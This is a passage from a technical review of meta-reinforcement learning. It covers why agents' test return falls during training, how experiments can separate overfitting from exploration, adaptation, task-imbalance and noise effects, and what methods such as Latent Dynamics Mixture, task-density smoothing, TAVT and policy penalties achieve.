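Suppose it does, and has a fixed chance of finding any given test goal in each of the first three episodes. With a 30% chance per episode, it would find 66% of the goals before the fourth, or about 18 of the 27. If a narrower search cut the chance to 5%, it would find 14%, or about 4. Given the gridworld's rewards and the average distance to a test goal, the mean test return in the fourth episode would fall from about 15 to about 1. Test return could fall this much without the agent forgetting how to respond to a goal in a new place.

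These chances are invented, and there are no direct measurements. The closest is Lee and Chung's count of the test goals each agent fails to reach. An agent can miss a goal because it never searches there or because it handles an unsuccessful search badly, and the count doesn't distinguish these cases. Lee and Chung also don't report policy entropy, a standard measure of how random an agent's actions are, for their main experiments.

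Research on ordinary RL supports a link between exploration and generalisation. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that policies trained to visit states as evenly as possible generalise well to new environments. But it also notes that random actions can be much less effective than a policy trained to explore, which weakens the explanation that RL² succeeds early in training by chance, through random actions.

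*Explore-Go* (2024) divides new tasks into reachable ones, whose states and rewards an agent could encounter in training, and unreachable ones. It finds that exploring more of the reachable states can improve performance on unreachable tasks too. Lee and Chung's test tasks are unreachable because their rewards never occur in training. Both papers study agents designed to explore, and they show that exploration can help, but not that a loss of exploration caused the decay in RL².

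A more predictable policy also gets less practice at recovering from unusual situations. If episodes last 30 steps, an agent that takes its preferred action 90% of the time will depart from it at least once in 96% of episodes. At 99%, this happens in 26% of episodes, and at 99.9%, in 3%. The agent then rarely trains on the histories that follow a mistake.

The agent's behaviour in those histories can still change, because the same weights control its response to every history. An update that improves the usual route may also alter what the agent does in those histories, and training no longer corrects the change. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls such unintended changes "churn", defined as changes in a network's outputs for states outside the latest training batch.

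*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found large churn in DQN, an RL algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In a typical run on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states.

That figure may not apply to the gridworld agent, which Lee and Chung trained with A2C. A2C adjusts action probabilities directly, whereas DQN's preferred action can flip when two estimated values are nearly equal. Churn can also be useful, since *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* found that it drives much of DQN's exploration and that reducing it can lower performance. In meta-RL, churn might therefore help the agent find new goals but also damage its behavior once it finds one. No published measurement appears to connect churn to test-return decay in meta-RL.

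The Half-cheetah results suggest which explanations could apply beyond the gridworld. LDM's test return decayed there even though the agent doesn't need to search for its target, so a loss of random exploration is an unlikely cause. Churn and the trade-off between loss and complexity could still contribute. Practice on generated tasks reduces the advantage of specialising in the real ones, so the crossover formula predicts that more of this practice will delay the fall. That fits the slower decay in the versions of LDM with more generated tasks, although those versions also practised less on the real tasks, which could also have slowed the decay.

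## How can an experiment tell overfitting from other causes of falling test return?

Test return can fall for reasons other than overfitting. For example, the agent may adapt in a way that hurts its performance, or it may gather poor information about new tasks. Training may favour some tasks at the expense of others, and noise can make a flat curve look like a decline. Researchers have used "meta-overfitting" for several of these problems, so the label alone doesn't identify the cause.

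### Does adapting make the agent worse?

Deleu and Bengio (2018) found in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* that MAML's gradient step can lower the agent's return, which they call negative adaptation. They trained MAML to make a simulated Half-cheetah and Ant run at target speeds. After training, they measured the return at each speed before and after one gradient step, based on about 20 episodes.

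The adaptation step raised return at most speeds, by about the same amount inside and outside the training range. But it lowered return at speeds of 0.6 to 1.1 for the Half-cheetah and 0.6 to 1.6 for the Ant, even on training tasks. The agents already performed best at these speeds before the step, and Deleu and Bengio suspect that the starting policy had specialised in them. MAML's training objective includes only the return after the step, so it has no term that penalises making a good starting policy worse.

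Return after adaptation is the return before it plus the gain from the step. In this invented example, test return after adaptation falls from 8 to 5 for two different reasons:

| | Return before the step | Gain | Return after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 4 | +4 | 8 |
| Late, with a worse starting policy | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| Late, with a harmful step | 7 | −2 | 5 |

A plot of return after adaptation alone would not show whether return fell because the adaptation step became harmful, even though the starting policy improved on new tasks. In that case, the agent would do better not to adapt. Measuring return before and after adaptation on the training tasks as well shows whether overfitting is involved. If the step does equal harm there, the adaptation method is the cause. If the gain from adaptation shrinks only on new tasks, the agent has learned a starting point from which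 it can adapt only to its training tasks.

Deleu and Bengio compared returns only at the end of training, so their results don't show whether negative adaptation grows over time or causes test-return decay. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure return before and after the adaptation step at many checkpoints.

Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gain from the adaptation step for a simulated humanoid that has to run in a target direction. They trained MAML agents on different ranges of directions and tested them in all directions. The gain rose almost linearly with final performance. Where the agents already did well, they still did well after the step. Where they did badly, the step usually made little difference or lowered return further. Mehta and colleagues consider this a sign of meta-overfitting,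 because the agents seem to adapt well to some tasks and neglect others.

That straight line may partly result from how the gain is calculated. The gain is the return after the step minus the return before it, so if final performance means the return after the step, that return contributes to both axes. If the two returns were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the gain would still have a correlation of 0.71 with the return after the step. Plotting the return after the step against the return before it avoids this problem.

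Deleu and Bengio found harm where the starting policy was strongest, while Mehta and colleagues found it where agents performed badly. An average over tasks could hide either pattern.

RL² adapts without a gradient step, but the first episode of a trial can serve as the measurement before adaptation. If an agent does worse in its fourth episode than in its first, what it has stored in memory is probably hurting it. An improvement is harder to interpret, because an agent may accept a low return in the first episode to explore.

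### Does the agent gather the wrong experience?

In training, PEARL infers the task from stored experience, which mixes many episodes. On a new task, it must infer the task from the few episodes it has just collected. It may fail because this experience differs from the data its encoder was trained on, even if its policy could handle the task.

Wang, Zhou and He (2020), in *Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested this by changing only the source of the context. They ran PEARL and their own agent, CASTER, on test tasks, giving each agent either stored transitions or transitions from its own exploration. Both contexts contained two episodes' worth of data. They used three problems in which an agent has to run at a target speed or reach a goal.

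PEARL did worse with data from its own exploration than with stored data. CASTER, which trains a separate policy for exploring, reduced this drop by up to 75%. Wang and colleagues chose the three test problems because they were the most prone to a mismatch between the two kinds of data, so the drop may be smaller on other problems.

The stored data help because they cover more of the task. While exploring for a goal with the Ant, PEARL collected rewards between about −7 and −3 over three episodes, compared with −25 to 0 for CASTER. A wider range of rewards helps the agent learn both where the goal might be and where it isn't.

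Wang and colleagues tried this swap on several versions of their agent, using a simple problem in which a point moves to a goal. Some versions had no separate explorer, one explored at random, and others had trained explorers. They all reached about the same return on test tasks when given stored data, but they differed widely when they used their own data, and the random explorer did badly. All of the versions could solve new tasks when they had good data, so their poor results came from how they gathered it.

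Wang and colleagues call the drop meta-overfitting, but their comparison uses only test tasks, so it can't show whether the agent has specialised in its training tasks. To test that, the experimenter needs to measure return at each checkpoint on both training and test tasks, with stored and self-collected experience for each. If self-collected experience lowers return equally on both sets of tasks, the mismatch between the two kinds of experience is a general problem. If the drop is larger on test tasks and grows during training, the agent's way of exploring may have become too specialised. The stored data for each task should also stay the same throughout, or a change in the data could look like a change in the agent.

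The source of the context can also confuse comparisons between papers. Wang and colleagues ran PEARL's public code and couldn't reproduce one of the published PEARL curves for the Ant. They suspect the original curve showed return on training tasks, with context taken from stored data.

Mismatched data can't explain the decay in the gridworld, because RL² gathers its own experience in both training and testing. But a similar swap could show why RL² lost test return there. An experimenter could let a checkpoint from near the peak play the first three episodes on a test goal. A checkpoint from the end of training would then receive the full record of states, actions and rewards and play the fourth episode.

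If the late agent then went to the goal, its own search must have been the problem. If it still failed, it must have become worse at using what it found. Running the swap on training goals too would show whether the late agent can use another agent's experience at all. The swap would also test the idea that RL² loses test return because it stops wandering into test cells.

### Do a few tasks dominate training?

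Test return can fall even when every test task also appears in training. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in *Connect the Dots*, using a tiny problem that they can analyse exactly. The paper is mainly about training language models to learn from a series of related tasks, and they use the tiny problem to explain why the mix of training tasks matters.

In each episode, the agent sees one of two pairs of numbers, (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), and chooses an action. Action 1 pays the first number and action 2 pays the second. The agent's log-odds of choosing action 1 are

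w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two numbers. The weights w₁ and w₂ let the choice depend on what the agent sees, while b is a fixed preference for action 1. (Chen and colleagues write b as the difference between two biases.) All of them start at zero, so the agent begins by choosing at random.

If the two pairs are equally common, b stays at zero on average and the agent learns to pick the better action. If the first pair instead appears 80% of the time, action 1 is usually right, and raising b is the quickest way to increase reward. According to Chen and colleagues' equations, b initially accounts for about four-fifths of the change in the log-odds. The agent soon becomes more likely to choose action 1 even when it sees (0.4, 0.6).

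An agent that always chose action 1 would earn the following average rewards:

| Mix of tasks | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 80% first pair, as in training | 0.56 |
| Equal mix | 0.50 |
| 20% first pair | 0.44 |

Choosing at random earns 0.50 on any mix. As the agent moves from random choice towards always choosing action 1, its training return rises towards 0.56, while its return on a test set with only 20% of the first pair falls towards 0.44. These curves look like overfitting, although the agent has practised both tasks throughout.

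In theory the preference is temporary, because the weights eventually grow large enough to overcome it. But in a simulation with the 80% mix, it still dominated the agent's choices after 800,000 updates. The preference became permanent when Chen and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

They then trained 11 agents with weight decay on mixes from 0% to 100% of the first pair and scored each on all 11 mixes. Agents trained on mixes with at most 30% or at least 70% of the first pair strongly favoured one action regardless of what they observed. With the penalty subtracted, the agent trained on the equal mix scored 0.5693 on every mix. Scores were almost as steady for agents trained on the 40% and 60% mixes, so a slight imbalance did little harm.

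This problem is much simpler than meta-RL because the agent sees the payoffs and doesn't need memory or exploration, but it shows why an experiment should report the return on each task. The return on the rarer pair would be low in training too, which would rule out a failure that affects only new tasks.

Imbalance can also arise when all tasks are equally common but some are easier. Mehta and colleagues trained MAML on an Ant with target speeds from 0 to 3 and plotted a learning curve for each speed. The curves rose steadily only for speeds near 0, where the robot barely has to move. At speeds further from 0, they flattened or began to fall. Some easy speeds outside the training range also had higher returns than hard speeds inside it, so a low return is not always due to an unfamiliar task.

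Matsumoto, Matsuba and Kujirai (2022), in *Robust Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-Based Task Sampling*, used the same code and the same range of speeds but trained for between 200 and 1,000 updates. They compared MAML with a method that begins with easier speeds and gives more practice on those with low scores. After 1,000 updates, the averages over the training range were almost identical, but the scores for individual speeds were not:

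| Ant, speeds 0 to 3 | MAML | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 44.51 | 44.08 |
| Variance across speeds | 1,168.51 | 354.19 |
| Highest score | 87.41 | 71.71 |
| Shortfall from the highest score at speed 3 | 115.62 | 69.13 |

The variances correspond to standard deviations of about 34 and 19 points. Matsumoto and colleagues say that MAML overfits to the easy speeds, but with longer training its scores tended to fall at speeds up to about 1 and rise at higher speeds. Longer training would therefore lower the return on a test set of slow speeds and raise it on a test set of fast speeds.

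Mehta and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which the easy speeds improved and the hard ones stalled or fell. They used final policies from 200 updates, so the two experiments may have captured different stages of training. In both cases, an average over speeds would hide changes in opposite directions.

Even a full set of scores can be hard to compare across tasks, because tasks can differ in how much reward is available. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that scaling rewards to a common range doesn't make different reward functions comparable. This matters less when tasks differ only in a goal's position or a target speed. For more varied tasks, separate curves are safer than a single average.

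### A protocol for the gridworld

The original gridworld experiment has only a disjoint test, but a new version could test for most of these causes at once. It could train on 12 of the 18 goals in the two training bands, reserving 3 for validation and 3 for a held-out test. It could also split the 27 goals in the middle into 9 for validation and 18 for a disjoint test. Experimenters would use the validation goals to make choices such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and the test goals only for the final measurements.

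With only three held-out test goals, missing one would lower the average by about 9 points, given the gridworld's rewards. The experimenter could repeat the training with six different splits, so that each of the 18 band goals serves as a test goal once, and combine the results. A continuous family of tasks, such as goals on a semicircle, would avoid the shortage of test goals.

At regular intervals, the experimenter would freeze the agent and run it on the same training, validation and test goals. *Few-Shot Learning for Dynamic Operations of Automated Electric Taxi Fleets* (2026) describes a similar routine for agents that manage taxis in cities with different layouts of charging stations. After each round of training, the agents run on layouts that never appear in training. They first interact briefly with each layout to build context, and the score comes from three runs without weight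 updates.

That routine draws a new batch of layouts each time, so the score can fall just because the batch is harder. Lee and Chung avoided this in their robot problems by evaluating on a fixed set of tasks. The taxi agents also act without randomness during validation, which reduces noise but could hide part of the decay. If a gridworld agent's early success depends on random moves, its early peak may disappear when it always takes its preferred action. Running each checkpoint with and without randomness would test this.

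Training return should be measured on the same frozen checkpoints as test return. Many researchers save time by plotting the rewards an agent collects while it learns. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers ordinary RL, points out that such estimates tend to be more optimistic than separate validation runs. If the training curve is made this way and the test curve comes from frozen checkpoints, the gap between them could be partly due to the difference in method.

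The held-out and disjoint tests are most useful together. Suppose that late in training an agent scores 23 on the training goals, 20 on the held-out goals and 8 on the disjoint ones. It loses 3 points on new goals from the same bands and another 12 on goals from a new region. Liu similarly defines one generalisation error for tasks from the training distribution and another for tasks from outside it. If the 3-point gap grows during training, the agent is increasingly fitting its particular training goals. If only the 12-point gap grows, the agent is becoming more specialised in the bands as a whole.

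Even a perfect agent would score differently on the three sets, so a fairer test is to subtract the agent's return from that of an oracle trained on all 45 goals, using the same goals for both. It also helps to track the oracle's return throughout training, because if it too falls on the test goals, missing tasks can't be the cause.

Varying the number of training tasks tests whether that number affects the fall in test return. The experimenter would train separate agents on, for example, 10, 30, 100 and 300 goals from a larger family, then compare their test return on the same unseen goals over the course of training. If the agents overfit a small sample of goals, test return should fall later or by less as the number of training goals grows.

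With the same total training, however, an agent with 100 goals practices each one only a tenth as much as an agent with 10. Its test return might fall later simply for this reason. Plotting test return against trials per goal, as well as total trials, would show how much of the delay remains when practice per goal is equal.

The ColorGrid experiment in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* is a useful model for such a sweep because it shows return on both training and unseen tasks for every combination of the numbers of layouts and reward functions. To detect a decline in test return, an experimenter would need to repeat these measurements at many points in training.

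All of this requires several seeds, with a separate curve for each. Mehta and colleagues trained MAML to move a point to a goal in a square, with five seeds for each range of training goals. When each coordinate lay between −0.5 and 0.5, all five runs converged. Only three converged with a range of −0.3 to 0.3, two with −1 to 1, and one with −2 to 2. An average over five runs like these mostly reflects how many failed. With the wider ranges, Mehta and colleagues also found a strong bias towards certain goals, but Matsumoto and colleagues found only a small bias with the same code.

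In the humanoid results, agents trained on directions from 0° to 180° had an average return of 221 at 30° over five runs. Those trained on the mirror-image range, 180° to 360°, averaged only 81 at 330°, also over five runs. The two tasks should be equivalent, so the averages should be similar over many runs. Because they can differ by 140 points over five, it is risky to explain a fall in test return from a handful of seeds.

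### How noise creates a peak

The simplest measure of decay is the highest test return minus the final one. This measure is biased upward even if the agent never gets worse, because picking the highest return favors lucky evaluations, while the final evaluation has average luck.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training. If Ḡ_h is the measured average return for option h, then

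E[max Ḡ_h] ≥ max E[Ḡ_h].

The left side is the score a researcher can expect to report after picking the best result, and the right side is the true average return of the best option. The same inequality applies if the options are checkpoints.

The size of the bias depends on the number of checkpoints. For s independent measurements with normally distributed noise, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives this approximation for how far the highest lies above the mean, in standard deviations:

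√(2 ln s) − [ln ln s + ln(4π) − 1.154] / √(8 ln s).

For 100 checkpoints, the formula gives about 2.56, and the exact value is 2.51. The exact value rises from 1.54 with 10 checkpoints to 3.24 with 1,000, so measuring more often increases the apparent decay, although it also makes a real peak easier to find.

Suppose an agent's true test return stays at 15 throughout training, and each measurement of a single run has a standard deviation of 4 points. Averaging eight runs reduces this to 4/√8, or about 1.4 points. Over 100 checkpoints, the average curve will peak at about 18.5, while its expected final value is 15. Return will therefore appear to fall by about 3.5 points, as much as if the agent had lost three or four test goals in the gridworld.

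The bias is larger if the experimenter finds each run's peak separately and then averages the drops. Each run then appears to drop by about 10 points, and averaging doesn't reduce that drop.

These figures assume independent measurements, which is close to the worst case. Neighbouring checkpoints usually perform similarly, so the bias is smaller than the figures suggest. A five-point moving average, like the one Lee and Chung used, would cut the bias in the averaged curve from 3.5 points to at most about 1.6, but it would also flatten real peaks.

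Using more seeds reduces the bias in choosing hyperparameters because it reduces the noise. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this bias against a reference of 250 runs per setting. The bias approached zero as the number of seeds grew. With ten seeds or fewer, which is common in published research, the usual method of tuning for each environment separately produced highly optimistic results.

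A better remedy is to find the peak with one set of data and measure the drop with another:

1. Divide the runs into two groups, for example seeds 1 to 4 and seeds 5 to 8.
2. Average the test curves in the first group and note the checkpoint with the highest return.
3. In the second group, subtract the final return from the return at that checkpoint.
4. Swap the groups, repeat the process and average the two drops.

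If the true curve is flat, the expected drop is now zero, because luck in the first group doesn't carry over to the second. If the decay is real, this method tends to underestimate it, since noise may lead the experimenter to choose a checkpoint near the true peak instead of the peak itself. Underestimating decay is safer than overestimating it when testing whether there is any.

Splitting by seed works poorly if the runs peak at very different times. The experimenter can instead choose each run's peak on the validation tasks and measure the drop on the test tasks. This removes luck that affects only one set of tasks. It can't remove fluctuations in the policy itself, because a checkpoint that happens to act well may score highly on both sets. Averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints, both at the peak and at the end, reduces this problem.

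Researchers using MAML usually reported only the best policy from 500 updates, which hides any later fall in return. Mehta and colleagues instead reported the final policy after 200 updates, which doesn't show whether an earlier one was better.

### Matching patterns to causes

More than one of these causes can be at work in the same run, so an agent may fit several rows of this table.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | Result that would support it |
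|---|---|---|
| Training return stays high, but held-out return falls | Overfitting to the particular training tasks | The fall comes later or gets smaller with more training tasks |
| Training and held-out return stay high, but disjoint return falls | Specialising in the region that training covers | The oracle's return on the disjoint tasks stays high |
| Training and test return fall together, as may have happened in Ant-direction | Unstable training, or collapse into a single behaviour | The oracle's return falls too, or the agent acts the same way on every task |
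| Return before adaptation holds steady, but return after it falls | Negative adaptation | The update lowers return on training tasks as well |
| Return falls with self-collected experience but not with stored experience | Poor exploration or mismatched data | The late agent recovers when an earlier agent explores for it |
| Return rises on some tasks and falls on others, including training tasks | Unbalanced training | Changing the mix of training tasks changes which ones fall |
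| Test return falls from its highest point, but other seeds show no drop from the same checkpoint | A lucky checkpoint | The apparent drop shrinks as the number of seeds grows |

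## What reduces the decay, and at what cost?

The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), which trains the agent on imaginary tasks as well as real ones. More training on imaginary tasks slowed the fall in test return on the simulated Half-cheetah but did not stop it. Some other methods have raised the final test return, but there is no evidence on whether they prevented a fall, and others are supported only by theory. Stopping training early requires the fewest resources, but it works only if the designer has validation tasks that resemble the test tasks.

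### How Latent Dynamics Mixture creates tasks

LDM has two separate encoders. The policy's encoder learns only from the return, as in RL². The other encoder is part of a task model like variBAD's. It summarises the trial so far as a vector m, which a decoder uses to predict the reward for each move. The task model is not used to choose actions.

Training usually splits the 16 workers into 14 ordinary and 2 mixture workers, which all share one policy and one task model. Each round of training has five steps:

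1. Each ordinary worker draws a real training task and spends a trial on it.
2. At every time step, the task model turns each ordinary worker's experience into a vector m.
3. LDM adds the 14 vectors together, using random weights that stay fixed for the whole trial.
4. The mixture workers move around in real training environments, but the decoder replaces their real rewards with rewards predicted from the mixed vector.
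5. The rewards of all 16 workers train the policy. The task model learns only from real tasks.

If one task rewards running east and another rewards running north, a mixture of the two may reward running north-east.

The weight on task i is

αᵢ = β × dᵢ − (β − 1)/n,

where n is the number of tasks in the mixture. The numbers d₁ to dₙ are random, never negative, and add up to 1. (They come from a Dirichlet distribution that makes every such combination equally likely.) The weights α also add up to 1, whatever the value of β.

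Suppose two tasks have goals at positions 2 and 4 on a line and, for simplicity, that mixing the vectors mixes the positions. With β = 1 and equal draws, both weights are 0.5 and the imaginary goal is at 3. No weight can be negative when β = 1, so the mixture always stays between the real tasks. With β = 2 and draws of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights are 2 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3 and 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3. These put the imaginary goal at 1.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.4, outside the range of the real goals.

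Lee and Chung tried values of β from 0.5 to 2.5 and found that 1 worked best in most of their experiments, but they used 2 for Ant-goal. Ant-goal's training goals surround the starting point, so an average of 14 of them tends to fall near the start. If the goals' distances are spread evenly over the training ranges, mixtures with β = 1 have a typical (root-mean-square) distance of about 0.6 from the start, while the test goals are between 1 and 2.5 away. Setting β to 2 raises the typical distance to about 0.9, so many of the imaginary goals are still closer than any test goal.

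Imaginary tasks also differ from real ones in that their reward function can shift during a trial, because the vectors m change as the ordinary workers learn about their own tasks. The reward function settles only once those workers have gathered enough experience.

### What LDM needs in order to work

With task mixing alone, the decoder tends to ignore m. LDM therefore adds dropout, which randomly hides part of a network's input during training. In the gridworld, dropout hides about 70% of the decoder's information on the cell the agent is entering. The decoder then has to rely on m, and it assigns high rewards to some of the test cells.

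Lee and Chung measured how much this matters by training LDM in the gridworld with four dropout rates, using four seeds for each:

| Dropout rate in the decoder | Result on the test goals |
|---|---|
| 0 | Slightly better than RL² at the end of training, by an insignificant margin |
| 0.5 | Better than with no dropout |
| 0.7 | Better again |
| 0.9 | Worse, because the decoder becomes hard to train |

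Most of LDM's advantage over RL² therefore depends on a good setting for the decoder.

Dropout made training unstable when Lee and Chung applied it to RL² itself, at a rate of 0.7 on the encoder's state input. They explain that a decoder's task is much easier than a policy's, because a decoder predicts only one reward at a time, while a policy learns from the outcome of many steps. They don't report results for RL² at a lower rate, so milder dropout might still help it.

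Training LDM was also unstable when the policy and the task model shared a single encoder. With separate encoders, an imperfect task model doesn't disturb the policy's context. VariBAD has a shared encoder, which may be why adding dropout to it is not a simple fix.

A larger β also has a drawback. In the second gridworld, where some test goals lie between the training goals and others lie beyond them, raising β increased the return on the outer test goals but reduced it on the inner ones, so no single value was best for both.

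In the main gridworld, LDM lost nothing on the training goals by the fourth episode, and it reached 19 of the 27 test goals. Training LDM on Half-cheetah-velocity for 50 million steps took 31 hours, compared with 25 for RL² and 10 for variBAD. These times are approximate because Lee and Chung ran several experiments on the same machine at once. LDM generates rewards but not movements, so it is limited to families of tasks that share the same physics.

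Mixreg, which blends observed states and rewards directly, took 28 hours and did worse than RL² in the robot problems. Blending two task vectors can still give a sensible task, but a blend of two robots' joint positions may not be a sensible posture.

### Smoothing the task distribution

Rimon and colleagues also generate tasks, but they stay close to individual training tasks instead of averaging many. Their method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve over each training task and adds the curves together. For tasks that differ in a single number x, such as the angle of a goal, the estimated distribution is

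f̂(x) = [1 / (N h √(2π))] × Σ exp(−(x − Xᵢ)² / (2h²)),

where X₁ to X_N are the training tasks and h, the bandwidth, is the width of each curve. The agent then trains on tasks drawn from f̂.

Suppose the two training goals are at 40° and 60°, and h is 10°. The estimated density is 0.024 per degree at 50° and 0.023 at 40°, so a goal midway between the training goals is slightly more likely than one at either of them. A goal at 50° is more than 3,000 times as likely as one at 100°. Smoothing can fill small gaps between training tasks, but it rarely produces a task far from all of them.

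The best bandwidth, h, depends on the number of training tasks, N. If h is too small, the estimate has a narrow spike at each training task, and the agent can still memorise those tasks. If h is too large, the estimate blurs real features of the task distribution. Rimon and colleagues show that h should shrink in proportion to (ln N / N)^(1/(2a + d)), where d is the number of quantities that describe a task. The value of a is between 0 and 1 and is larger for smoother task distributions.

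With this bandwidth, the best policy for the estimated distribution satisfies, with probability at least 1 − 1/N,

regret ≤ 2 × C × T × V × C_d × (ln N / N)^(a/(2a + d)),

where C is the largest cost of a step, T is the length of the trial, V is the volume of the space of possible tasks, and C_d is a constant that depends on d. For a smooth distribution with a = 1, and ignoring the logarithm, halving this limit takes 2^(2 + d) times as many training tasks. That is 8 times as many when d is 1, 32 times when d is 3, and 4,096 times when d is 10.

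Many task families have fewer important dimensions than their description suggests. Rimon and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for a version that first compresses the tasks with principal component analysis, which finds the straight-line directions along which they vary most. The exponent then depends on the smaller number of dimensions, but the bound gains a term for the information lost in compression. This term grows with T² and may stay above zero however many tasks there are.

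Principal component analysis can't flatten a curve like the semicircle, so Rimon and colleagues used variBAD's neural encoder in their experiment instead. Their agent, VariBAD Dream, trains normally for 5,000 rounds, then collects the encoder's vector from the end of each real trial. It fits a smooth distribution to these vectors and samples new ones from it. The decoder turns each new vector into a "dream" task by predicting the task's rewards.

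They compared it with ordinary variBAD in the semicircle experiment:

| Training goals | Workers on real and dream tasks | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Not reported | Both agents fail to generalise |
| 20 | 12 real, 4 dream | VariBAD Dream is higher |
| 30 | 10 real, 6 dream | VariBAD Dream is higher |
| 40 | Not reported | VariBAD is already near optimal, so there is little to gain |

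Rimon and colleagues describe the improvement as modest but consistent. It appears only in the middle of the range, where the training goals are dense enough to smooth but too sparse for variBAD alone. They give the returns only as curves and don't discuss whether variBAD's test return fell from an earlier peak, so the experiment supports smoothing as a way to narrow the generalisation gap, but not specifically as a way to prevent decay. Fifteen runs took about 24 hours on a machine with four graphics processors, and they don't report the time for the dream tasks separately.

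They also tried making dream tasks with random weighted averages, as LDM does. With both 20 and 30 training goals, this did worse than smoothing. They suggest this is because the goals lie on an arc, and averages of points on an arc fall inside it, where there are never any goals. In the gridworld, averages tend to land between the two bands of training goals, which is where the test goals are. The better method for generating tasks therefore depends on where the test tasks are, which the designer may not know in advance.

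### Checking that virtual tasks make sense

*Task-Aware Virtual Training* introduces TAVT, an agent that mixes tasks with the same weight formula as LDM but does more to make the mixed tasks realistic. TAVT builds on PEARL, so it reuses stored experience.

TAVT first learns how different the training tasks are from each other. The distance between tasks i and j is

D(i, j) = average of [ |Rᵢ(s, a) − Rⱼ(s, a)| + η × W(Pᵢ(s, a), Pⱼ(s, a)) ],

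taken over stored states s and actions a. The first part is the difference between the rewards. In the second part, W measures how far apart the predicted next states are, and η sets how much this counts. The encoder learns to place tasks so that the distance between their vectors matches D. As a result, vectors for target speeds line up in order of speed, and an average of two vectors is more likely to represent a speed in between.

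TAVT then mixes the vectors of two or three training tasks, with β = 2. LDM mixes 14, which pulls its mixtures towards the average task. A decoder generates both rewards and next states for the mixture, and two further checks correct it:

- The encoder reads the generated experience and produces a new task vector. Training penalises any difference between this and the vector that generated the experience.
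- A second network learns to tell generated experience from real experience, and the decoder learns to make the two harder to tell apart.

Wrong next states are especially harmful because they lead the agent to overestimate its future rewards. When tasks differ in their physics, TAVT therefore mixes 10% of the generated next state with 90% of the real one. If the real next speed is 2 and the generated one is 3, the agent trains on 2.1. This makes training more stable, but the virtual task's movements stay close to those of a real training task.

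The virtual tasks also guide exploration. At test time, the agent acts for a while as if it were in one virtual task, then switches to another. In Ant-goal, it reached a wider range of places this way than PEARL did during exploration.

The clearest scores are success rates at the end of training on two Meta-World robot-arm skills, reaching and pushing, with 50 training goals and five seeds. Amago is an agent that uses a transformer and learns from stored experience.

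| Skill and test goals | RL² | VariBAD | LDM | Amago | TAVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, same region as training | 95% | 73% | 76% | 71% | 98% |
| Reaching, inner region left out of training | 86% | 82% | 87% | 93% | 96% |
| Reaching, outside the training region | 73% | 82% | 79% | 43% | 99% |
| Pushing, same region as training | 98% | 88% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| Pushing, inner region left out of training | 79% | 83% | 77% | 98% | 98% |
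| Pushing, outside the training region | 38% | 65% | 72% | 83% | 92% |

Across the four disjoint tests, TAVT averaged 96%, compared with 79% for LDM, 78% for variBAD and 69% for RL². LDM's imaginary tasks gave it almost no advantage over variBAD in these tests, unlike in Lee and Chung's own experiments. LDM also did worse than RL² on goals from the training region. Imaginary tasks may not be the cause, because the RL² results come from a different code base, and variBAD, which ran on the same code as LDM, fell short by a similar amount.

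The comparison between TAVT and RL² also mixes several differences. TAVT learned from 10 million steps of stored and reused experience, while RL² had 100 million steps without reuse. Removing the virtual tasks from TAVT is a fairer test of their effect, and it significantly lowered the final test return on Half-cheetah-velocity and on a walking robot whose weight changes between tasks. Replacing TAVT's checks with a simpler decoder that uses dropout, as LDM does, also significantly lowered the return.

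None of this shows that TAVT prevents decay. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* includes learning curves for the robot arm, but discusses them only as evidence of faster learning and higher final success. TAVT could have reached a higher final score by avoiding a decline or by learning more useful behaviour from the start.

According to its paper, TAVT needs more memory and trains more slowly because it has several extra networks. It also has many settings to tune, although most stay the same across problems.

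### Penalising the policy

A simpler approach leaves the tasks alone and makes it costly for the policy to be too certain. Tamar and colleagues add a penalty to the cost of each step:

penalty = λ × the square root of the sum of π(a | h)² over all actions a,

where π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. With two actions, the square root is 1 if the agent always picks the same one and about 0.71 if it picks each half of the time. When λ is 0.1, being completely certain costs an extra 0.03 per step, so the agent commits fully to an action only if that saves more than 0.03.

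The penalty makes the trained policy stable, which means that leaving out any one of the N training tasks changes its cost on any task by at most κ/(λN). Stability limits overfitting, because no single training task can have much influence. With probability at least 1 − δ, it leads to the bound

regret ≤ 2λT + 2κ/(λN) + (4κ/λ + 3CT) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where κ = 2D²C²T²A. A is the number of actions, and D limits how much more likely a history can be in one task than in another. A stronger penalty shrinks the terms that contain κ/λ but increases the first term, because the agent acts more randomly than it should.

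Even in the best case, the bound on regret remains high. In a trial of 10 steps with two actions, a largest cost of 1, D = 1 and δ = 0.05, the largest possible regret is 10. With a million training tasks, no choice of λ brings the bound below that. With ten million, the best λ lowers it to about 7.

For a finite set of possible tasks, Tamar and colleagues prove a more favorable bound on regret that doesn't contain D. If λ shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), so does the bound, and eight times as many training tasks halve it. The bound is weaker when some tasks are very rare.

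The penalty has a more basic limitation on disjoint tests. Like the rewards, it is weighted by how often each history occurs in training, so it has no direct effect on how the agent responds to histories that never occur. In the gridworld, these include every history in which the agent has searched all 18 training cells and found nothing. The penalty could still help indirectly, because a more random agent encounters more situations during training.

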